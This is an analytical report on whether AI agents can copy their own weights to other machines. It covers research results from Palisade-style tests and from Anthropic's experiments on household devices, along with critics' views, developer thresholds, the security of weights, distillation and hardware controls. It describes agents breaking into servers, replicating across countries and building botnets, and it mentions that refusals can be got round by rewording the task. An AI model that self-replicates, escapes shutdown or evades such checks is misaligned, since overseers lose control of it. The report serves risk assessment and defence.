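| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
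| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability. Refusals can make a large difference in practice, as they did for GPT-5.4, but they were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. Changing the task's stated purpose could get around a refusal, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away. The rates without refusals are therefore the better guide when someone is launching copies deliberately.

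The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing another developer's model on an easy target, not the chance that Claude could escape from Anthropic. The installed copy, Qwen3.5-122B, would then have to spread using its own abilities, and that model produced a working replica only 19% of the time.

The share of runs that produced a working model rose from 6% with Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% with Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a gap of nine months. Very little of the rise came from better hacking. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights across in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model in 29. Because the target was easy enough for Opus 4 to break into every time, this comparison doesn't test whether Opus 4.6 would do better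 against a hard one.

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets weak. Each was a web application with a single flaw that was easy to exploit, and none had the layers of defence that a company would normally add. The applications also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do. They told the agent which server to attack, and the server had suitable GPUs and enough free disk space. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find reachable, vulnerable servers with such GPUs, which they think would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

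The small Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger model of the previous generation, while running on one GPU. Air and colleagues say it "matches" GPT-5.4, since both scored 33%, but the match is rough. With so few runs, the plausible ranges are about 22–47% for the Qwen model and 20–50% for GPT-5.4. The setups also differed, because the Qwen models split the job between two agents and the GPT models did all of it in one session. Still, within about a year, an ability that was rare in the leading models of 2025 had reached a model anyone can download.

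#### From one copy to a chain

An outbreak would require copies to make further copies, so Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could do this. They saved the state of a machine after a successful replication and started a new agent from it against a different target. Excluding refusals, as before, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. Combined with the 19% success rate at the first step, these rates give about a 0.1% chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each. An agent that could try many targets would have better odds.

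In a separate demonstration, the researchers let Qwen3.6-27B run without restarting it at each step. Given one instruction, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared the machines and their flaws beforehand, and they stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

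Because replication is fast, an AI system could keep spreading even if most of its attempts failed. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that survived for ten days, the typical time companies take to detect an intrusion, could make at least 240 attempts. Its reproduction number would reach 1 if only one attempt in 240 succeeded. But this calculation assumes that another suitable machine is always available, and a real copy might spend most of its ten days looking for one. The supply of vulnerable GPU servers could therefore limit spread much more than the agent's skill does.

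Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and expect that better ones would raise the success rate. Some evidence for this comes from a purpose-built worm that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 467*. The prototype, by researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' own GPUs to work out how to infect more. Clark credits the combination of open-weight models and a well-designed harness for the worm's abilities.

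This appears to be the June 2026 paper mentioned in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, but this one devised its attack as it went, based on the machines it found. The researchers kept it in an isolated network and withheld some operating details to prevent misuse. Clark writes that self-replicating AI viruses "are here", which is fair if he means a working laboratory prototype. Whether they could survive on networks outside the lab is a separate question.

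### Copying to household devices

The machines in Palisade's test needed data-centre GPUs. Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman wanted to know whether an AI agent could copy itself using cheap household electronics instead. They published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the paper's three main results.

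In the first result, an agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar device. These included a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a computer with a gaming GPU, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The agent was installing a different model, Llama3.1-8B, so this too tested installation rather than strict self-copying.

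The agents did better when earlier agents left them notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that success rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The Czech account gives a range of 61–84% for agents with notes, so the benefit seems to have varied. Even 61% is an improvement, and it required no retraining. If agents outside tests shared notes in the same way, a success rate measured on the first copy would underestimate that of later copies.

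For the second result, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them, because no single box had enough memory. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. The researchers set this up by hand, so they showed that the boxes could run the model, but not that an agent could have taken over the boxes and installed it.

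At this speed, reproduction would be slow. According to volny.centrum.cz, setting up inference alone would take 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. In ten days, a copy that needed 28 hours per attempt could make 8 attempts, and one that needed 150 hours could make only one. But hardly anyone checks a TV box for intruders, so a copy there might last far longer than ten days. Digital Trends reports that the population would double in roughly a day, which is hard to reconcile with those set-up times.

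The third experiment came closest to testing the whole cycle. Zhou and Freeman built a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with a firewall around it. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2 completed the cycle, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* also reports. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that "stronger models" also succeeded; these were presumably closed models.

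The imitation devices let GLM-5.2 in without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was too large to run on the devices, so it directed the operation from a separate server and installed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Whoever controlled that server could have shut down GLM-5.2. The Llama copies might then have stopped spreading, since Anthropic found that small models struggled to complete the whole process reliably.

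Zhou and Freeman have tested most of the parts of a self-replicating system, but not a complete system. The only model that could manage the whole replication cycle did not fit on the devices. Anthropic's warning that a replicator would have no central point to switch off applies to a system whose model can both manage the cycle and fit on the devices.

#### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect that gap to close. They estimate that a small model will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, though they call this estimate rough. Anthropic adds that small replicators able to copy their own weights "may be possible soon after".

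This forecast is more modest than some of the coverage suggested. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, small models will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. But a model could match GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test, where access required no password, and still fail against password-protected devices. Running the same test in January on the best small models released by then would check the forecast.

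At the end of October 2026, two months before the deadline, the experts interviewed in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* still described self-replicating small models as a future development. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, said he would have guessed summer 2027 as the time to be really worried, but that Anthropic might know more than he does. His guess is about half a year later than Anthropic's date.

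### What the critics dispute

Many objections concern how easy the researchers made the experiments. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, says Palisade's environments were "like soft jelly". He says in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticizes Anthropic's experiments more harshly, saying the setup was engineered to succeed and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

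Both research groups concede much of this. Air and colleagues list the missing defences themselves and say their contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, not the break-in itself. They also argue that hacking ability is improving separately. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they reply that the direction of progress matters more than the present limits.

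That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the problem will never arrive, but it doesn't answer O'Reilly's point about companies, because Palisade measured progress only on soft targets. A model can improve from 6% to 81% on those without getting any better at attacking a well-run network. His objection is weaker for cheap home electronics, whose owners don't know about medium-level monitoring. Some off-brand TV boxes ship with weak security much like that of Anthropic's imitation devices.

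O'Reilly also thinks the models' size would make them easy to detect, because each new machine would require sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could notice large transfers, but point out that companies that work with AI routinely move big models, so the transfer might not look unusual there. Models are also shrinking. At the same precision as the 119-gigabyte Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 26 gigabytes. Transferring that much data would still be conspicuous in an ordinary office, but perhaps not in a data centre, which is also where the GPUs are.

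Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, questions whether "self-replicating" is the right word. A worm puts a complete working copy of itself on each new machine, but Anthropic's 15 boxes each held a fragment of one model, which Bailey calls "not full propagation". He expects a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) to install a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

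His distinction affects how one should count copies. If it takes 15 boxes to run one model, then 15 captured boxes are one copy, which must capture 15 more to reproduce. An agent could therefore take over thousands of devices but have far fewer working copies. Anthropic estimates, according to both the Czech and Chinese accounts, that a botnet of some two million devices could run about 133,000 copies, with the combined output of about 40 data-centre GPUs. The distinction does not remove the danger, because a network that spreads without full copies can still be hard to stop.

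Bailey also thinks the threat is less novel than Anthropic implies. Earlier botnets ran on many kinds of device, though people had to adapt the software to each kind. AI could automate that work, and he expects this to "change the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than produce new kinds of attack. O'Reilly notes that malware has copied itself for decades, but he credits Palisade with what is probably the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a server to copy itself there. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School describes the result as a computer worm that can plan.

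If they are right, ordinary security is the right defence and special controls for AI may add little. Bailey says that even misbehaving agents "are going to have a hard time" against well-protected devices. But the planner could still matter, because it lets an agent keep trying on a device nobody prepared it for. The experiment with nine types of hardware suggests it will often succeed. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, is worried by this possibility even though Anthropic's tests took place under controlled conditions.

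Ciaran Martin, who used to head Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects mostly to the alarm. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he calls Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Anthropic did have reasons to exaggerate, since it competes with the open-weight models that its post warns about and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies are worried about recklessness at other AI companies. Both could be true, and neither motive affects the number of imitation devices that GLM-5.2 reached.

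Without the exaggeration, the experts' views are fairly similar. Bailey told Engadget that he thinks self-replicating models are real and that "we'll see them", but he doubts they will take the form, or have the consequences, that Anthropic describes. The most defensible estimate is probably that of Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She says in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that nobody yet knows how likely autonomous spread is, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

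### The developers' thresholds

While these results were improving, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped treating the ability to replicate as a trigger for safeguards, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a more capable model needs stronger protection, initially listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply a strict set of safeguards called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it only a "checkpoint", which a model could reach without needing ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

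OpenAI made a similar change in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for severe risks. It moved autonomous replication from the "tracked" categories, which can delay a release, to a list of research subjects. Even a perfect score on a replication test would not now delay an OpenAI model's release by itself.

Air and colleagues do not give either company's reasons. A developer could argue that copying is harmless in itself and that the danger lies in what the copies can do, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, for which it can set other thresholds. This is partly right, since a model that can copy itself but do nothing harmful would mostly just waste electricity. But a threshold for hacking might miss a rise in copying ability. A test that measured only break-ins would have found hardly any difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 on Palisade's first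 target, because Opus 4 broke in every time and Opus 4.6 almost every time. Yet Opus 4 seldom left a working model behind, while Opus 4.6 usually did.

A developer could also use a replication threshold to decide when to protect its weights more carefully, because a stolen model that can spread by itself is harder to contain. For open-weight models, such a threshold is useful only before release. The two companies' policies never covered the models that copied their own weights in Palisade's test. Those were all Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops and anyone can download.

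## Whether model weights can be kept from spreading

The Qwen models' weights were published, so nobody had to steal them. Closed models are harder to spread because their weights are stored only on machines that the developer or its cloud providers control. Good security can probably keep most criminals from stealing those weights, though perhaps not a determined state. But it can't stop other developers from building an equally capable model and publishing its weights, and recently they have needed only about four to seven months to do so.

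### How developers protect the file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that a developer should guard its weights above all else, because they combine the results of everything expensive about making a model. A thief who steals them avoids the cost of training, which the report puts at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power for inference, at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees know, so a developer can't count on keeping it secret.

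Weights are easier to guard because the file is so large and because few people need to read all of it. Researchers and engineers use the weights constantly, but most can work through an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. A developer can also keep the weights on systems with few connections to its other networks, and limit how much data leaves those systems so that nobody can move a terabyte out in an afternoon.

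In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres eventually. Fully isolating the weights also conflicts with developers' business, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour.

AI agents make it harder to limit access to model weights. A developer that uses agents for its research may give them much the same access as its staff. In July 2026, agents coordinated attacks from inside OpenAI's network, which is a good reason to treat such agents as possible insider threats.

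### The five security levels

A RAND report sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources and defined a security level to match each class. Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its *Securing AI Model Weights* that the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking and estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

| Security level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
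|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Even the highest security level offers no guarantee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Small risks also add up when several developers hold comparable models. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights within three years is about 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

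Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached because the information isn't public, and the speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets for models that reach particular capabilities, which doesn't mean the company has met them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but it left sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope. Going by the company's own description, that sounds like level 3 at best.

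Level 3 security, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, may do more to prevent unsupervised copies than the step up to level 5, which is meant to stop states. A state that steals a leading model wants an advantage over its rivals, so it has good reason to guard the weights and watch what it runs. A criminal group is more likely to sell the weights, launch copies and lose track of them, and a disgruntled or idealistic employee might post the weights online. Level 5 would still matter if a state lost control of its copies or used them carelessly in attacks, but unsupervised copies are less likely to spread that way.

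### What a limit on outgoing data can do

A limit on outgoing data exploits the size of the file. The time a thief needs is easy to calculate:

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ permitted bytes per second

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 trillion bytes. Transferring it at 1 megabyte (a million bytes) a second would take 1.05 million seconds, or about 12 days. A model with 27 billion parameters would take 27,000 seconds, or 7.5 hours. Many models work reasonably well at half a byte per parameter, which would cut these times to about six days and under four hours.

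Whether 12 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft. If the developer takes ten days, the typical time to detect an intrusion, and the thief starts copying at once, the copy of the large model would still be incomplete when the theft was discovered, but the small model would have been fully copied on the first day. To make copying the small model take 12 days as well, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 26 kilobytes a second.

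Such limits are practical because language models normally output text, which takes up little space. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second is enough for 250,000 tokens a second, or 50 each for 5,000 users. A service with millions of users needs a much larger total allowance, so its developer has to make sure nobody can use all of it to move the weights.

A limit on outgoing network data helps against an outside intruder or an AI agent trying to send out its own weights. It doesn't stop a person who carries out a drive, or someone with the authority to raise the limit or send the weights to another data centre. It also can't protect small amounts of information, such as the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can pass to a competitor in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*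 (2026) identifies 44 ways of obtaining this knowledge. A rival who has it can train a similar model without touching the original weights.

### Known leaks and the missing thefts

In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models were LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, and neither leak involved a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023, about a week after applications opened, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model Mistral had shared.

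Both companies had already sent the weights to people outside, so a limit on outgoing data would not have prevented the leaks. The leaks show that terms of use offer a developer little protection once hundreds of people have the file. Any plan to share a dangerous model's weights with selected outsiders carries the same risk.

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be likely even if the risk were quite high. In the example of five developers, each with a 10% yearly risk, there is still a 21% chance that three years pass without a theft. Some thefts might also stay secret, because the owner still has the original file and may not notice the copying, or may notice and prefer not to announce it.

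### How soon other models catch up

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the best models overall, using its own index that combines results from many tests of ability. For each day from January to late May, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score higher than the earlier leading model.

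Epoch AI acknowledges two reasons to think the real lag is longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, so the index leaves some of them out.

For self-copying, hacking ability is more relevant than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.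 The evidence for the longer lag is weaker because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

Other estimates are close. The Decoder reports that researchers at Lyptus found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones on offensive hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capability. It's hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, which suggests it has since shrunk, but Epoch's average for general ability rose slightly from three months. The newsletter Interconnects also warns that common measures test models in simple setups, without the harnesses that developers train them to use.

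A model that trails by six months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Abilities also reach cheaper hardware quickly. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched what frontier models could do a year or less earlier.

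The benefit of protecting a particular set of weights shrinks with time. If a thief gave away a leading model on the day it launched, defenders would lose around half a year of preparation. Open-weight models would probably already have made a stolen year-old model redundant. A developer with limited security staff should therefore worry most about its newest models, including unreleased ones.

The lag could also grow if fewer companies published their best weights. Most open-weight models near the frontier come from a few Chinese developers, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These developers could stop publishing their weights, or their government could make them stop. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

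### Distillation

Distillation is one way for a developer to catch up with a stronger model. The developer sends that model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Securing the stronger model's weights does not prevent this, because distillation does not require access to them. The developer appears to be an ordinary customer receiving ordinary answers.

Distillation is a standard technique that companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude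 in China, and it says the developers used resellers who managed large networks of accounts.

The accusations grew during the year. In a June letter to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September it published a wider report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a news story carried by WDEZ, Anthropic now attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and accused seven Chinese developers in total. The two periods overlap, so the totals for Alibaba shouldn't be added together.

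Distillation is hard to stop partly because each account's use can look ordinary. The June figures work out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by its pattern, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, aimed at one narrow ability. It has built detection tools, tightened checks on new accounts and started sharing information with other companies. But the reseller can replace accounts that Anthropic bans.

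The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports another accusation from September. Anthropic claims that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. One case involved nearly 300,000 questions. Anthropic believes that Moonshot then trained on the answers.

The American government made its own accusation in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. People had already noticed K3 calling itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.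 This fits the accusation but is weak evidence by itself, because the internet now contains a lot of text written by Claude, which any developer's training data might include.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three developers named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account, and Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the dispute pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about K3, and that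 some credited its technical innovations.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. The timing argument isn't very strong. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a developer that is already collecting answers can start learning from a new model almost at once.

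Anthropic can see its own server records, so its claims about the accounts deserve some weight. But it hasn't published the data outsiders would need to check them, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved the Chinese models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results.

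Whether Anthropic or the Chinese ministry is right makes little difference for containment. If Anthropic is right, customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, however well the developer guards the weights. If the ministry is right, other companies can reach the same abilities through their own research. The answer matters more for choosing a remedy, because better checks on customers would slow distillation but not independent research.

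### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete file that works without further contact with the developer. The developer can delete its own page, change the licence for later versions and ask hosting sites to take copies down, and law-abiding companies might cooperate. But these steps don't remove copies from private drives, and people can make any number of new copies from a single one. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

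A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the monitoring and other controls it has over a hosted model, so it can't correct a mistake later. Even a good tamper-resistant safeguard would have to be in place before release.

The danger from a published model may fade over time. Anyone can still download LLaMA, but few people worry about it because newer models are better at everything an attacker would want. However, a better harness or further training can make an old model more dangerous than it was at release.

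Outsiders had little time to assess the danger of Kimi K3 before the release of its weights. Moonshot launched the model on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. UK AISI planned to test the model's hacking ability once the weights were public. A bad result could still warn defenders, but it would come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### The encryption precedent

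The United States tried to control the spread of software in the 1990s by treating strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export encryption products and could usually get one only if the keys were short, often 40 bits. Such keys were weak even then. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to break one, using spare time on his institute's computers.

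People abroad who wanted strong encryption got it despite American export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. The controls didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the source code of a later version, and volunteers in Europe scanned it to rebuild the program legally. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 countries. The American government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

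The controls failed to prevent the spread of encryption, but they delayed its everyday use. For years the standard foreign version of the Netscape web browser had only 40-bit encryption, and most people use whatever their software comes with. In 2015 researchers found many websites still accepted the weak keys introduced to comply with the controls, which left their visitors open to attack.

The precedent is most relevant to national rules on publishing weights. An American ban on open-weight models would not bind foreign developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot, just as American law couldn't bind foreign programmers in the earlier case. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply.

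The comparison with PGP is much weaker for weights that a developer keeps secret. The mathematics behind PGP was already public, and a good programmer could write a similar program on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding a leading model from a published description takes expensive training, even if distillation lowers the cost. PGP's code also fitted into books, whereas a trillion bytes of weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages. And running a large model takes specialised chips, which governments may be able to control. A developer's security therefore has a better chance of stopping the spread of weights than the encryption rules had of stopping the spread of PGP.

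Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so restricting it did harm, and many people became safer when the controls failed. An AI agent that can copy itself may harm people who never chose to run it. Delaying its spread by a few months is therefore more valuable than delaying the spread of encryption was. But failure would also be worse, because the agent could find more computers to run on by itself, which a leaked copy of PGP could not do.

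## Whether control of computing hardware can stop copies from running

Model weights can't run without hardware, so a government that controlled the hardware could limit unsupervised copies even after the weights had become public, when the developer's security no longer helps. This works best against projects that need thousands of chips. But a single copy may need only one gaming graphics card, and the US government designed its current chip rules mostly to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese companies.

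### Why chips look easier to control than files

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control computing power more easily than the other inputs to AI. Large-scale AI work is easy to detect, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can measure how much computing power somebody has. And a small number of companies dominate several steps in making the chips, so governments can apply pressure to those few companies.

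Some of these advantages don't apply to unsupervised copies. A copy that runs on two GPUs doesn't stand out in a data centre with thousands of customers. Pressure on the chipmakers affects chips they haven't sold yet, but not the ones already in data centres, offices and homes. Keeping a copy off a chip is still possible in principle, but somebody has to do it separately on every machine, including machines whose owners don't know that an AI agent might try to use them.

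Because inference needs so few chips, it is also hard to choose a threshold for monitoring. A threshold of 10,000 chips, which Barnett estimates is enough to train a leading model, would miss the copies, while a threshold of two would require a government to deal with every university department and small company that uses AI.

### How little memory a copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model generally needs enough fast memory to hold all its weights:

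memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 26 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 13 gigabytes. Splitting it across 15 devices leaves just under 0.9 gigabytes on each, which is how Zhou and Freeman could run a model of this size on cheap TV boxes. The devices actually need somewhat more, because they also have to store the text the model is working on.

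| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One high-end gaming GPU |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 61 GB | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 such GPUs |

Hardware limits look more promising for the largest models. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 80 gigabytes each, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, slightly too little for Kimi K3 at this precision. But stronger compression could make the model fit. A server with a lot of ordinary memory could also run it without any GPUs, though very slowly.

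### How soon new abilities reach consumer hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a single top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI assumed that one of these GPUs could handle up to about 40 billion parameters. It appears not to have updated the estimate since.

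The real lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models?* uses private tests and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same holds for models on gaming cards, the lag would be about one to two years.

Even so, hardware controls would not work for long. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model on Palisade's first target, came out in February 2026. By Epoch's estimate, a gaming card could run a model of similar general ability 6 to 12 months later, between August 2026 and February 2027. If the lag were twice as long, a gaming card could do so by February 2028. General ability only roughly predicts how well a model can copy itself, but Qwen3.6-27B could already copy itself in Palisade's test using one GPU.

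Copies might also run on hardware less powerful than gaming cards. According to 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Anthropic thinks self-copying would probably work only with smaller models and would threaten devices in homes and small businesses first. The report lists smart ovens, televisions, robot lawnmowers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment, which contain small AI chips. Governments seem unlikely to license all of these devices, so any protection for them has to come from ordinary security.

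### Identity checks on cloud customers

To rent a server, a copy of an AI system needs an account and a way to pay. If a cloud provider must verify its customers' identities before renting to them, a copy with no human help may be unable to open an account.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented computing, and their foreign resellers, to set up written programmes for identifying customers. The law firm Blank Rome compares these to banks' customer checks. Under the proposal, the department could also restrict access for certain foreign people or countries. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the rule would cover free trials as well as paid services. Including free trials would help against unsupervised copies, since many of them would have no money.

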